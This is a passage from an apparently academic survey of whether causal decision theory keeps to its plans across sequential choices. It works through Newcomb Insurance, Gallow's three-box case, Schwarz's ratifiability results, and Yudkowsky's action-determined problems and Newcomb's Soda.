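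Suppose she picks A. She can now end up only with A or B, so the probability that the predictor forecast C is 10%. B is worth $100 more than A if the forecast was A or B, and $200 less if it was C. The causal advantage of B over A is 0.9 × $100 − 0.1 × $200 = $70. This exceeds the fee, so she pays to swap. If a is her probability of keeping A, Gallow's formulas give 70a − 70 for keeping it and 70a − 60 for swapping, so swapping is $10 better whatever the value of a.

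The boxes are symmetrical, so she will pay $60 whichever one she picks first. The box she ends up with is worth $0 on average, so she loses $60 on average. She could have had that box for free by picking it first and declining to swap. An evidentialist declines to swap because she expects any box she ends up with to be worth $0.

The mechanism is the same as in Newcomb Insurance. If the agent initially thinks the three forecasts are equally likely, all the boxes have a causal expected utility of $0. Picking A and keeping it is then among her best plans, and picking A and swapping costs her $60. But picking A rules out ending up with C, which lowers her probability that the predictor forecast C from 1/3 to 1/10, and this is enough to make her pay for the swap.

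This result is harder to avoid by refining CDT. Gallow relies only on the principle that, in a choice between two options, an agent must take an option if it would have the higher causal expected utility whichever she chose. Many causalists who reject the orthodox theory, including Gallow, accept this principle. In a comment on one of Schwarz's posts, Gallow pointed out that plans that seem permissible at the start have impermissible continuations here. Schwarz agreed that the standard condition appears to fail for plans that are permissible in this weaker sense.

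Gallow accepts that the causalist will lose money but denies that this makes her irrational. If she cannot bind her future self, then her earlier self, who picks the box, and her later self, who swaps it, are like separate agents who cannot coordinate. He calls the outcome an intrapersonal tragedy of the commons, in which a series of rational choices leads to predictable ruin. He also points out, as does Weatherson, that evidentialists do worse than causalists in some other sequences.

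Schwarz rejects the comparison with a tragedy of the commons, because such a tragedy cannot arise among agents who care only about the total good. The agent who picks a box and the agent who later swaps it both want the largest total payoff. Schwarz instead compares the case to Newcomb's problem. An evidentialist who picks A probably has an empty box, because the predictor expected her to keep it. A causalist who picks A probably has a bill for $100, because the predictor expected her to swap it for B. The arrangement therefore favours evidentialists. This explains why the causalist would rather not keep A once she has it, but it is still odd that she didn't pick B in the first place and keep her $60.

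### The argument from control

In his main defence of causalists, Schwarz accepts that an agent should not choose an option if she knows that another would make her better off, because she should make the most of her present situation. But he denies that this supports a similar principle for sequences of acts. At any moment the agent directly controls only her present act, and Schwarz argues that she should treat her future acts like those of another person.

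A principle of this kind for groups would clearly be wrong. Suppose two people in a prisoner's dilemma both defect. Each would have done better if both had cooperated, and better still if she alone had defected. But neither could have brought about either result, since neither controlled the other's choice, and each chose the better of her own two options.

In Newcomb Insurance, suppose the agent is about to take one box and expects to bet "accurate" afterwards. She knows that taking both boxes and betting "inaccurate" would pay $50 more, but that plan differs from hers at both stages, and she is never able to change both. If she took both boxes now, she would still bet "accurate" later. The predictor probably forecast one-boxing, in which case she would get $25 instead of $125. By the time she bets, she has already taken one box.

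Schwarz concludes that the table of four plans misdescribes the agent's situation. The table would be correct if she made both choices at once and controlled them together, but she can't control them together when she makes one after the other.

He also denies that she really changes her preferences. If she is confident from the start that she will take one box, she already thinks the forecast was probably one-boxing and that she would do better to bet "accurate". She prefers taking both boxes and betting "inaccurate" to what she actually does, and still does when the time comes to bet. She may say she should have taken both boxes, but this isn't genuine regret, because she knows she would then have bet "accurate" anyway.

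This defence removes the reversal only along the path she actually takes. If she is 99% confident of a one-boxing forecast, the plan to take both boxes and bet "inaccurate" has a causal expected utility of $173, the highest of the four plans. But if she did take both boxes, she would no longer want to bet "inaccurate". The standard condition covers this case because it concerns what she would think after following the plan, even if she never follows it. Schwarz's general doubts about the standard condition apply here too.

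Weirich (2015), in his review *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, gives a similar reply. Ahmed had doubted whether CDT gives any reason to apply the principle to single choices but not to sequences. Weirich finds one in the difference between direct and indirect control, which he set out in a 2010 book. An agent controls her present options directly, so rationality requires her to compare them. She controls a sequence only indirectly, through its separate acts, and the sequence is rational if those acts are.

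The argument from control succeeds against the general principle for sequences, but the prisoner's dilemma is an imperfect model for Newcomb Insurance. The two prisoners want different things, whereas the agent wants the same money at both stages. Schwarz makes this point when he rejects Gallow's comparison, and he admits that Newcomb Insurance remains puzzling. The agent's desires do not change, she updates by conditionalisation, and she expects to choose rationally, so one would expect her plans and acts to agree. Since she wants the same thing at both stages, the disagreement must come from the probabilities she uses at each stage under CDT.

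### Ahmed's rejoinder

Ahmed thinks the mistake is to treat present acts specially. In his paper on sequential choice, he traces the causalist's losses to the idea that agents have a special perspective on the acts they are considering, from which they may ignore evidential connections that any observer can see. The argument from control gives a reason for this perspective, but an agent who adopts it still has to accept its consequences.

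Ahmed draws out one of these consequences in *Frustration and Delay*. One of two boxes, A and B, contains $1,000,000 and the other is empty. A brain scan that is, say, 99% reliable has already indicated which box the agent will eventually take, and the million is in the other one. She can take A now, take B now, or accept $1,000 and choose between the boxes in five minutes. Accepting the $1,000 neither affects nor provides evidence about which box she will eventually take or where the million is.

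She turns down the $1,000 and takes a box immediately, even though it seems obvious that she should accept the money. By her causal calculation, the value of taking A now is $1,000,000 times her probability that the million is in A, and similarly for B. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one box is worth $500,000 or more to her. When she considers accepting the $1,000, she treats her later choice as an event to forecast, and she predicts that she will almost certainly pick the empty box. Waiting is therefore worth only $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000 to her.

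Ahmed considers the natural objection that CDT cannot have this result. If the agent favours B now, she would still favour B in five minutes, so it seems she should accept the $1,000 and then take B. He answers that taking B later is not one of her present options. She can now only leave the decision to her future self, whose choice she has to forecast. Ahmed quotes the causalist James Joyce, who also holds that an agent should evaluate her future acts as possible outcomes of her present choice.

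Ahmed and Schwarz therefore largely agree about how CDT works but disagree about whether its results are acceptable. An observer would expect the agent to end up with the empty box 99% of the time whether she chose now or later, and would advise her to accept the $1,000. The agent, however, gives herself at least a 50% chance of the million if she chooses now and a 1% chance if she waits. Ahmed's argument requires only that it is irrational to refuse $1,000 when accepting it would have no other effect. Unlike Jack Spencer's related argument from his Guaranteed Principle, it doesn't assume that the agent knows she will follow CDT later.

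Causalists say much the same about the $1,000 in the transparent box in Newcomb's problem, where taking it makes no difference to whether the agent gets the million. Requiring the agent to deliberate until her probabilities settle does not help them either. Ahmed shows that, whatever her probabilities are, at least one of the boxes looks better to her than waiting, so no amount of deliberation will lead her to accept the $1,000.

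## Conditions under which causal decision theory keeps to its plans

CDT is dynamically consistent if the agent has stable desires, updates by conditionalisation and is confident in her own rationality, and act–state independence also holds. A causalist who meets only the first three conditions can still abandon her plan, as she does in Newcomb Insurance, because her own first move changes her probabilities for the forecast.

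### A consistency theorem

Suppose that each state K in a finite tree settles what the agent would observe and how each plan would turn out. Suppose also that her values never change, that she conditionalises on everything she learns (including what she has done), and that no move at any choice node changes her probabilities for the states. Then if a plan has maximal causal expected utility at one node, so does its continuation at every later node that the plan gives her a positive probability of reaching.

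As in the proof for EDT, it is enough to consider one step, from a node n to the next node n′.

If n is a choice node, the best plan p consists of an act A followed by a continuation r. Let r′ be any other plan available at n′. When the agent arrives there, she has learned only that she has done A, so:

U_n′(r) = Σ P_n(K | A) u(A then r, K) = Σ P_n(K) u(A then r, K) = U_n(p)

The first equality relies on conditionalisation and stable values, and the second on independence. Likewise, U_n′(r′) equals the value at n of "A then r′". Since p was at least as good as that plan at n, r is at least as good as r′ at n′.

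If n is a natural node, the agent learns which of E₁, …, E_k is true, and p assigns a response rᵢ to each Eᵢ. Grouping the states by what she would observe gives:

U_n(p) = P_n(E₁) U_n₁(r₁) + … + P_n(E_k) U_n_k(r_k)

Here U_nᵢ(rᵢ) is the sum of P_n(K | Eᵢ) u(rᵢ, K) over the states. By conditionalisation and stable values, this is also the value she will give to rᵢ after learning Eᵢ. The weights P_n(Eᵢ) are the same for every plan. If some response r* were better than rᵢ after Eᵢ, replacing rᵢ with r* would raise the total by P_n(Eᵢ) × [U_nᵢ(r*) − U_nᵢ(rᵢ)], so p would not have been the best plan.

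The fruit grower's sums had this form, so she could improve her response to one forecast without changing the value of her response to the other.

The argument for natural nodes applies Savage's sure-thing principle. *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability* notes that orthodox CDT satisfies this principle for any event that is causally independent of the agent's choice. Huttegger and Rothfus credit Raiffa as one of the first to connect the principle with dynamic consistency.

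### What each assumption does

Strotz's saver shows why values must be stable. His probabilities never change, but he gives more weight to 1957 once it arrives.

Conditionalisation ensures that the agent revises her probabilities as her plan assumed she would. Suppose the grower plans to follow the forecast, hears a warning, and raises her probability of frost only to 0.3 instead of the 0.75 that conditionalisation requires. Leaving the fruit then seems worth 0.7 × $80,000 = $56,000, more than the $40,000 from picking early, so she drops her plan.

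The restriction to nodes with positive probability is necessary because a response to an observation with probability zero adds nothing to the value of a plan. A best plan may therefore contain a foolish response to something the agent is certain will not happen. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) studies agents who receive such evidence, such as a governor in colonial India who pays a bounty for dead cobras and then finds that people have started breeding them. The paper's model specifies what the agent will believe after a surprise, but she does not anticipate holding those beliefs, so she has no reason to plan for them.

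Only the argument for choice nodes uses independence. So on the material reading of plans, a causalist's own choices can change her ranking of plans but news never can, while the opposite is true for an evidentialist. Orthodox CDT is therefore consistent in every tree where no choice comes after another choice, however good the predictor is. Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes is an example, because the agent looks first and then makes her only choice. In longer trees, independence has to hold only for acts that precede a further choice. The last choice on a branch can be strong evidence about the world without causing inconsistency, because the agent has no later choice at which to abandon her plan.

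### Newcomb Insurance with a guessing predictor

To see the theorem at work, suppose that the predictor in Newcomb Insurance forecasts one-boxing for 60% of people, picked at random. The agent knows this, so her probability for a one-boxing forecast is 0.6 whatever she does. Her four plans have these values:

| Plan | Causal expected utility |
|---|---|
| Take one box, bet "accurate" | 0.6 × $125 − 0.4 × $75 = $45 |
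| Take one box, bet "inaccurate" | $75 |
| Take both boxes, bet "accurate" | $25 |
| Take both boxes, bet "inaccurate" | 0.6 × $175 − 0.4 × $25 = $95 |

She plans to take both boxes and bet "inaccurate". After taking them, she still thinks there is a 60% chance that the forecast was one-boxing and therefore wrong. The bet on "inaccurate" is now worth 0.6 × $75 − 0.4 × $25 = $35, and the bet on "accurate" is worth −$35. This $70 gap equals the gap between the two plans at the start, and she carries out her plan. An evidentialist would do the same, since V and U are equal under independence.

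It matters whether the forecast is correlated with the choice, not how often it is right. In Stalnaker's example, a predictor who always forecasts two-boxing is right whenever the agent two-boxes, but the forecast is the same whatever the agent chooses.

Independence is sufficient for consistency but not necessary. If the correlation is weak and the plan starts with a large enough advantage, the agent may still follow it. An agent who starts with a probability of 0.6 for a one-boxing forecast still prefers to bet "inaccurate" after taking both boxes, as long as that probability stays above 0.25. If taking both boxes lowers it to 0.3, betting "inaccurate" is worth $5 and betting "accurate" is worth −$5.

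The theorem would cover every problem if rational agents had to regard their acts as independent of the past while deliberating. Ahmed examines several arguments for this demand and rejects them. The best of them, as Schwarz reports it, is that a deliberating agent treats "what will I do?" as the same question as "what should I do?". A gambling addict's past relapses give him no reason to gamble, so they are irrelevant to what he should do and, on this argument, also to what he will do. Schwarz replies that the two questions differ, at least when deliberation begins, because what the addict then expects to do depends partly on his record. He agrees with Ahmed that the demand is unmotivated. If they are right, the theorem applies only to problems in which the agent regards her acts as independent of the past, which excludes agents who believe in a reliable predictor.

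### Keeping the predictor and changing the test for plans

Schwarz proves a different result that allows for reliable predictors. He changes the test a plan must pass before the agent may adopt it, rather than restricting how acts bear on the past. He considers simple sequences of choices in which the agent learns nothing relevant about the world between one choice and the next.

Orthodox CDT ranks plans by the agent's current probabilities. Schwarz thinks she can rationally choose an option only if it still has maximal causal expected utility once she supposes that she will choose it. Philosophers call such an option ratifiable. For a plan p, the condition is that, for every alternative p′:

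Σ P(K | p) u(p, K) ≥ Σ P(K | p) u(p′, K)

Both sides use the probabilities the agent would have if she were going to follow p. The test therefore reflects the evidence p gives about the predictor, but still compares p with its alternatives causally, holding the prediction fixed. An agent who has settled on a ratifiable option has no reason to switch, so Schwarz describes her as in equilibrium.

A problem can have several equilibria, and Schwarz distinguishes two versions of CDT that treat them differently. Permissive CDT lets the agent choose any ratifiable option. Best-equilibrium CDT, which he prefers, lets her choose only a ratifiable option with the highest expected utility, where each option's expected utility is calculated on the supposition that she chooses it.

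His central lemma concerns the continuation of a ratifiable plan. If a plan P maximises causal expected utility conditional on P, then so does its continuation at every later point. Schwarz proves this without using states K. He writes P(X // B) for the probability of X on the causal supposition that B, which may differ from the conditional probability P(X | B), and he makes two assumptions about this kind of supposition:

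- No-Backtracking: let A describe the agent's acts up to some point and B her acts afterwards. If she is certain of A, she remains certain of it on the supposition that B.
- Similarity: if she is certain of A on the supposition that B, then supposing B is equivalent to supposing A and B together.

Suppose that the plan consists of acts A₁ to A_n and that the agent has reached the second choice. Conditional on the plan, she is certain of A₁. By No-Backtracking, she is still certain of A₁ if she supposes other later acts, B₂ to B_n. By Similarity, supposing those acts alone is the same as supposing the whole plan A₁, B₂, …, B_n. The original plan was at least as good as this alternative plan, so its continuation is at least as good as B₂ to B_n. The same argument works at any later choice.

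Permissive CDT therefore satisfies DC3, the standard condition that a choosable plan has a choosable continuation. By the second choice, the agent has conditionalised on her first act, A₁. If she then supposes that she will carry out the remaining acts, her probabilities match those she had at the start when she supposed the whole plan. Performing A₁ cannot change her comparison of plans, because she had already counted it as evidence. Evidentialists avoid inconsistency in the same way, by Rothfus's lemma about choice nodes.

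In some problems, however, permissive CDT satisfies DC3 only because it approves no plan. This happens in the original Newcomb Insurance, and Schwarz finds the same in Psycho Insurance, the case of the button and the bet.

### Two Buttons

Best-equilibrium CDT does not satisfy DC3. Schwarz shows this with a case called Two Buttons, in which an agent first decides whether to press one button and then whether to press another. A predictor whom she regards as infallible has foreseen both choices and wired the buttons accordingly:

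| Plan | Predictor expected only the first button | Predictor expected anything else |
|---|---|---|
| Press both | $12 | $10 |
| Press only the first | $12 | $0 |
| Press only the second | $12 | $0 |
| Press neither | $15 | $0 |

Pressing both is the only ratifiable plan. If the agent settles on it, she knows she is in the right-hand column, where $10 is the most she can get. If she settles on pressing only the first button, she knows she is in the left-hand column, where pressing neither would pay $15. If she settles on either of the other plans, she expects to get nothing and would do better by pressing both.

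Once she has pressed the first button, she can no longer press neither. Pressing the second button is still ratifiable, since it pays $10 and stopping would pay nothing if the predictor expected her to press both. But stopping is now ratifiable too, because if she settles on it, she expects $12 from either option. Stopping is the better equilibrium, so best-equilibrium CDT requires her to stop and abandon the only plan it allowed. Permissive CDT lets her either press or stop, so she may still carry out the plan.

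The reversal happens because her first act removes an alternative. Pressing neither button never had the highest value in equilibrium, but its $15 prevented her from settling on pressing only the first. Best-equilibrium CDT is sensitive to such changes because it compares equilibria, and removing options can create new equilibria.

### From plans to single acts

Schwarz cares more about DC1, which requires each act in a choosable plan to be a rational choice when its turn comes. The value of a single act depends on what the agent would do afterwards, so he needs two further assumptions to show that permissive CDT satisfies DC1:

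- Future Determinacy: the agent is never uncertain what she would choose at later points, on the supposition that she makes a given choice now.
- Strong Centring: if she is certain that she will choose A₁ now and A₂ to A_n afterwards, she is certain that she would choose A₂ to A_n on the supposition that she chooses A₁ now.

Let P be a ratifiable plan, and suppose that at some point another act B seems better than the act A that P assigns. By Future Determinacy, the agent knows exactly what she would do after B, so B has the same value as a complete continuation that begins with it. By Strong Centring, A has the same value as the rest of P. The continuation that begins with B would then be better than the rest of P, which contradicts the lemma.

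Schwarz considers Strong Centring debatable and Future Determinacy implausible as a general assumption. Future Determinacy can fail when two later options would be equally good, and an act may then be worth more than any complete plan that contains it.

For example, suppose an agent can take $6, or refuse it and pick one of two identical boxes. A predictor has put $10 in whichever box she would pick if she refused, and she has no idea which one that is. If she has settled on taking the $6, the plan to refuse and pick a particular box has a causal expected utility of 0.5 × $10 = $5, whichever box it is, so taking the $6 is a ratifiable plan. But refusing, judged as a single act, is worth $10, because she would then pick the box the predictor expected her to pick. Permissive CDT therefore permits the plan to take the $6 but forbids taking it when that choice is judged as a single act.

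Schwarz calls a scenario bizarre if Future Determinacy fails and some plan continuations of equal value are worth more as a disjunction than separately. He shows that, given his other assumptions, permissive CDT satisfies DC1 in every scenario that is not bizarre, and he leaves open whether it does in bizarre ones. This example is bizarre and DC1 fails in it, which answers part of that question.

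### Newcomb Insurance With A Coin

Best-equilibrium CDT can violate DC1 even when the agent knows exactly what she would do later. Schwarz shows this by giving the agent a third option in the first stage of Newcomb Insurance, which is to toss a fair coin to decide how many boxes to take. The predictor infallibly foresees whether she will choose one box, both boxes or the coin, but not how the coin will land.

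If she chooses among whole plans, the only ratifiable one is to toss the coin and bet "inaccurate". Once she has settled on tossing, she thinks the two forecasts are equally likely. Tossing and betting "inaccurate" pays $125 on average if the forecast was one-boxing and $25 if it was two-boxing, so the plan is worth $75, and no other plan is worth more. If she settles on taking one box, she expects a one-boxing forecast, and taking both boxes and betting "inaccurate" looks better. If she settles on taking both boxes, taking one box and betting "inaccurate" looks better.

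If she makes the choices separately, she knows that she will bet "accurate" after choosing one box or both boxes, and "inaccurate" after tossing the coin. All three first moves are then equilibria:

| First move | Bet that follows | Expected total if she has settled on this move |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | "accurate" | $125 |
| Toss the coin | "inaccurate" | $75 |
| Take both boxes | "accurate" | $25 |

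Best-equilibrium CDT recommends that she take one box and bet "accurate", although the only plan it permits begins with a coin toss, so it violates DC1. It satisfies DC3, because if she tossed the coin, she would still want to bet "inaccurate" afterwards. Permissive CDT satisfies both conditions here, since it also allows her to begin by tossing the coin.

The agent does better when she cannot control both choices at once. If she can control both, she cannot rationally intend to take one box and expects $75, whereas without that control she can rationally intend it and is certain of $125. Schwarz advises her not to bind her later choice, even if she can. Once the contents of the box are fixed, greater control is never a disadvantage. If the box holds $100, tossing and betting "inaccurate" has the same expected payoff as taking one box and betting "accurate", namely $125. If the box is empty,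 the first plan is worth $25 and the second loses $75. But an agent who can control both choices is more likely to face an empty box.

Schwarz proves that, outside bizarre scenarios, best-equilibrium CDT violates DC1 only when having control over the whole sequence of choices would be a sign of worse options. The equilibrium that the agent would pick as a planner remains an equilibrium when she makes the choices one by one. If she then finds a better equilibrium, it can only be because choosing it would indicate that she has been given better options.

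This is a reasonable excuse for the failure of DC1, but it leaves causalists with a trade-off. In Psycho Insurance, Schwarz finds three apparent equilibria at the first stage: pressing the button, which loses $0.50; not pressing, which gains $0.50; and indecision, which breaks even on average. Best-equilibrium CDT selects not pressing, while permissive CDT seems to allow the certain loss from pressing. Schwarz counts this as a reason to prefer the best-equilibrium version, but that version does not always keep to its plans.

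He adds that pressing may not be an equilibrium. An agent who is sure that the predictor expected her to press might decline the bet if, contrary to her expectations, she did not press. She would then get $0, so pressing would no longer look best. Permissive CDT would then avoid the loss, but only given a substantial assumption about what an agent would believe after an act she never expected to perform.

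### Gallow's objection

Gallow's three-box case appears to be a counterexample to the lemma. Only the plans to keep the first box seem permissible at the start, but CDT then requires the agent to pay for a swap. In his comment on Schwarz's post, which made the predictor infallible, Gallow concluded that CDT violates both DC3 and a much weaker principle, that at least one permissible plan should be permissible to carry out.

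Schwarz replies that none of the six plans, which combine a first pick with keeping or swapping, can be chosen. For example, if the agent settles on keeping A, she should expect to find $100 in B. He distinguishes choosing an act, which involves forming an intention, from merely performing it. Schwarz explains in *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)* that in pathological cases CDT recommends a state of indecision, in which all the acts under consideration look equally attractive. On one view of such states, an unconscious, chancy process then selects an act. The agent performs the act without having chosen it, so she has adopted no plan, and DC3 is satisfied.

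Gallow's case could still be a counterexample if the agent had a randomising device, because randomising and then keeping the box would be a choosable plan. Schwarz replied that the agent should keep the box if she does not find out which one she has. If she does find out, his result does not apply, because it covers only sequences in which the agent receives no new information. Gallow had taken this restriction to exclude only unexpected information, since an agent always expects to learn what she has chosen. Schwarz liked this formulation but pointed out that nobody can foresee how a coin will land, or how a state of indecision will end. He admitted that it is odd for this information to make so much difference.

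In a later post, Schwarz calls the three plans without a swap "weakly acceptable", because the agent could rationally end up performing them when her indecision is resolved. He is not worried that their continuations fail. He would be more worried if, before picking a box, she preferred to keep whichever one she picked but knew that she would then prefer to swap it.

He argues that she can prefer to swap from the start. The predictor has foreseen both her first pick and whether she will swap. If the predictor expected her to swap, her box contains a bill for $100 and the next one is empty. If the predictor expected her to keep her box, her box is empty and the next one contains $100. Either way, the next box is worth $100 more than hers, so swapping leaves her $40 better off after the fee.

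This argument makes her preference for swapping stable, but she still regards every plan that includes a swap as worse than one that does not, whatever the forecast was. Schwarz's reply to Gallow is sound as a defence of the lemma, which concerns only choosable plans. It gives less support to the view that a causalist could form a plan in this problem and follow it.

Gallow also defends a consistency principle by limiting its scope. The principle is that if an agent choosing among A, B and C may rationally decline A, she may also decline it when she must either take it now or choose between B and C later, provided that she will stay rational, keep her desires and learn nothing unexpected. CDT appears to violate this principle in the three-box case. An agent who follows CDT would choose C over B and A over C. If A is offered first, she foresees that declining it would lead her to choose C,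 so she must take A. By the same reasoning, she must take B if B is offered first.

Gallow responds by denying that the smaller choices are genuine parts of the larger one. In pairwise choices, the agent prefers B to A, C to B and A to C. Adding C to a choice between A and B gives her a new reason to favour A, because she prefers A to C and C to B. Gallow proposes that a smaller decision is part of a larger one only if the extra options create no such cycle of preferences. Causalists can accept the principle with this restriction, but they still pay the $60, because the restriction changes only which decisions the principle compares.

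### Interventions and closest worlds

Halpern and Piermont (2024) make a further consistency claim in *Subjective Causality*, which uses causal models made up of variables and equations. Factors outside the model fix the exogenous variables, and the equations determine the endogenous variables from these and from one another. An intervention do[Y ← y] replaces the equation for Y with the constant y and leaves the other equations unchanged. The paper's theorems concern single decisions, but it ends with some remarks about sequences of decisions.

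They state that an agent who uses a causal model will be dynamically consistent about sequences of primitive interventions, which simply set variables to values. If she prefers do[Y ← y, Z ← z] to do[Y ← y, Z′ ← z′], then in the model that results from do[Y ← y], she must prefer do[Z ← z] to do[Z′ ← z′]. This is because setting Y and then Z has the same result as setting both at once, or setting Z first.

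They note that order may matter for other interventions. Suppose a government plans to raise interest rates, and also to cut taxes if unemployment is high. If the higher rates affect unemployment, whether the government cuts taxes can depend on whether it checks unemployment before or after raising rates.

Halpern and Piermont expect models based on Lewis's account of counterfactuals to lose some consistency, even for primitive interventions. In these models, doing something takes the agent to the closest possible world where she has done it, and which world is closest depends on the world she starts from. Bjorndahl and Halpern (2023), in *Sequential Language-based Decisions*, formalise this with a selection function, which picks out the world that results from an incompletely described act. For instance, "set the minimum wage to $15" does not specify whether businesses will close or replace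 workers with machines. To model two acts in sequence, they apply the function twice, the second time starting from the world selected the first time.

Suppose a government could combine a higher minimum wage with either job training or a tax cut. In the closest world with the higher wage and training, firms keep their workers, and the government likes this package best. But in the closest world with the higher wage alone, firms automate. If the government raises the wage first, the closest world with training added might still have the machines, and the government might now prefer the tax cut and abandon its plan halfway. This cannot happen in a causal model, because the equation for automation yields the same value once both policies are in place, whichever came first. That is an idealisation, since firms that have bought machines may not get rid of them. Modelling this would require separate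 variables for automation at different times.

Schwarz's lemma avoids the problem in Lewis-style models because Schwarz evaluates every alternative on the supposition that the agent is in fact following her plan. So both when she plans and when she continues, she measures closeness from a world that already includes her earlier acts.

The claim about causal models is consistent with Newcomb Insurance, where setting the number of boxes and then placing a bet are both simple acts, because the two cases differ in how the agent's probabilities change after she acts. In Halpern and Piermont's comparison, she moves to a model with a new equation but keeps her probabilities for the exogenous variables. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) similarly distinguishes setting an act from observing it. Setting an act by intervention leaves the probabilities of all background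 factors unchanged, while observing it rules out those that would have led the agent to do something else. Act–state independence removes this difference for the factors that determine the results.

A causalist could stay dynamically consistent by continuing to treat her past acts as interventions and so keeping her original probabilities after acting, but in Newcomb Insurance this would be a mistake because she would be ignoring good evidence. If she began with a probability of 0.6 for a one-boxing forecast and took both boxes, she would still value the bet on "inaccurate" at $35. Against a predictor who is right 99% of the time, that bet loses $24 on average.

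Halpern and colleagues extend the framework to agents who intervene repeatedly and learn about the causal model from the results. After each intervention, the agent multiplies her probability for each model by the probability that it would have produced what she observed, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If she observes nothing, her probabilities stay the same, so intervening is never in itself evidence about the model. She reaches what they call a steady state when her best action produces only results that her beliefs can explain, which gives her no reason to change her action or her beliefs. Those beliefs may still be false. In one of their examples, a tribe performs a ritual before dawn every day because its members think the sun would not rise otherwise, and since they never skip it, every sunrise they see fits their theory.

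## Problems in which the world responds only to what the agent does

A causal decision theorist keeps to her plans when her acts do not change her probabilities for the states that determine her outcomes. That condition rules out Newcomb Insurance and most other problems with a reliable predictor, so anyone who uses the consistency theorem to defend CDT needs a reason to set those problems aside. They might argue that such problems are unfair tests of a decision theory, or that a rational agent never faces them because someone who is really deliberating treats her own acts as independent of the past.

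### Acts already performed and decisions still to come

Yudkowsky classifies decision problems by their mechanism, the steps that determine what each agent receives. A mechanism can include random draws and facts about the outside world. He calls a problem action-determined if the only facts about the agent that enter the mechanism are acts she has already performed. For example, suppose a man can press a brown button, which trips a lever and delivers $1,000, or an orange one, which pops a balloon and releases $10,000. His payoff depends on which button he has pressed and on nothing else about him.

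A problem is decision-determined if the mechanism can also depend on what the agent will do at a choice she has yet to make. In Newcomb's problem, the mechanism depends on her choice at 7 a.m., before she has acted, when the predictor fills the opaque box or leaves it empty, and again at 8 a.m., when she takes one box or both. Every action-determined problem is also decision-determined, but Newcomb's problem shows that the converse is false. In both kinds of problem, how the agent arrives at her decision makes no difference.

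According to Yudkowsky, causalists facing action-determined problems are never dynamically inconsistent, never pay to commit themselves in advance and never prefer to have less information. He adds that no other kind of agent does better in these problems. He argues that an agent's choice can affect her results in them only through the consequences of her act, all of which CDT takes into account. He offers no formal proof, and his definition of action-determined problems is slightly too broad for the claim to hold.

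### Does it matter when the agent decides?

Suppose a causalist knows that she will face Newcomb's problem tomorrow, with a predictor who is 90% accurate and has not yet examined her. If she irrevocably binds herself to take one box, she causes the predictor to expect this, and her expected payoff is 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000. If she stays free, she will take both boxes, and her expected payoff is 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,001,000 = $101,000. She would therefore pay up to $799,000 to bind herself today, but nothing once the predictor has filled the box or left it empty.

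To decide whether this counts as dynamic inconsistency, Yudkowsky proposes a test he calls time-invariance. A problem is time-invariant if performing a given act at a given time brings the same outcome no matter when the agent decided on it. In such a problem, an agent has no good reason to pay to decide early, because deciding on the same act at the last moment brings the same outcome without the fee. McClennen's game between Row and Column may fail the test, since Column may have to commit himself in a way that Row can verify. Newcomb's problem passes because the predictor foresees late decisions as reliably as early ones, so people who take one box average $900,000 however late they decide.

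The causalist replies that early and late decisions have different effects. If she commits herself today to taking only one box, she also causes the predictor to fill it. If she decides tomorrow, she can affect only which boxes she takes. She prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000 at both times, so she has not reversed any preference. Yudkowsky accepts that causalists can dispute the charge of dynamic inconsistency on this ground, but he thinks they cannot dispute the broader charge of reflective inconsistency, which means wishing that one had a different decision procedure.

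On the standard definition, whether the causalist is dynamically consistent depends on what counts as a plan. Consider the plan to stay free and take one box. If adopting this plan today would lead the predictor to expect one-boxing, the plan is worth $900,000 today, and the causalist will abandon it tomorrow. But if the plan is only a description of a future act, that act cannot influence a forecast made before it, and taking both boxes is $1,000 better from the start. An agent who cannot commit herself to a resolution can plan only in this second sense, because the predictor will not be fooled by an intention she is going to drop. She is therefore right to reply that she pays to change the predictor's behaviour, as Column would pay to change Row's.

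### Newcomb's Soda

Yudkowsky answers that evidentialists can make a matching excuse, and invents a problem, Newcomb's Soda, to show it. Researchers in a clinical trial randomly assign a volunteer one of two sodas. One creates an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream and the other for vanilla. After drinking the soda, she picks one of the two ice creams. The researchers pay $1,000,000 to everyone who drank the chocolate soda and, separately, $1,000 to everyone who eats vanilla ice cream. Of the earlier volunteers who picked each flavour, 90% had drunk the matching soda.

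An evidentialist gives her options these values:

| Ice cream | Committing herself before she drinks | Choosing after she drinks |
|---|---|---|
| Chocolate | 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000 | 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000 |
| Vanilla | 0.5 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $501,000 | 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000 |

Before the random draw, an evidentialist would rather commit to vanilla than to chocolate, because a commitment made then is no evidence about the draw. Once she has drunk the soda, she picks chocolate. A causalist prefers vanilla at both points.

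The problem is time-invariant because vanilla pays $1,000 no matter when she decides on it. The evidentialist can object that early and late decisions convey different news. Yudkowsky thinks that if we reject this excuse, we must also reject the causalist's excuse that early and late decisions have different effects. In his view, the difference that matters is a difference in outcomes.

This is a fair argument for treating the two theories alike, but on the standard definition both are dynamically consistent here. The evidentialist learns nothing about the soda before she chooses, so the problem belongs to the class in which Rothfus's lemma guarantees consistency. Freely picking vanilla is bad news about the soda whether she considers it before or after drinking, but binding herself to vanilla is a different act. If she compares whole plans, she doesn't want to bind herself, because staying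 free and picking chocolate has a desirability of $900,000.

She wants to bind herself only if she evaluates that step on its own. The sodas are equally likely and 90% of choices match them, so she must consider herself equally likely to pick either flavour. Staying free is then worth 0.5 × $900,000 + 0.5 × $101,000 = $500,500, which is $500 less than binding herself to vanilla. She therefore violates Schwarz's condition DC1, which requires each act in a choosable plan to be a rational choice when she comes to perform it.

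*Chocolate Ice Cream After All?*, an essay written in reply to Yudkowsky, defends EDT in another way. It argues that if a volunteer commits herself, the 90% figure applies to her only if earlier volunteers committed themselves too. If they did, committing to vanilla is already bad news, and an evidentialist should commit to chocolate. But researchers who assign sodas at random after people have committed themselves could match 90% of the commitments only by luck, so the earlier volunteers must have chosen freely.

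A reader of the essay objected that anyone who firmly followed EDT or CDT would pick the same flavour whichever soda she drank, so her choice would not be evidence of which soda it was. The author replied that the soda might influence which theory a volunteer finds convincing. The case works only if something like this is true, and then the evidentialist in the table cannot be sure that she will follow EDT.

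### An action-determined problem in which CDT fails

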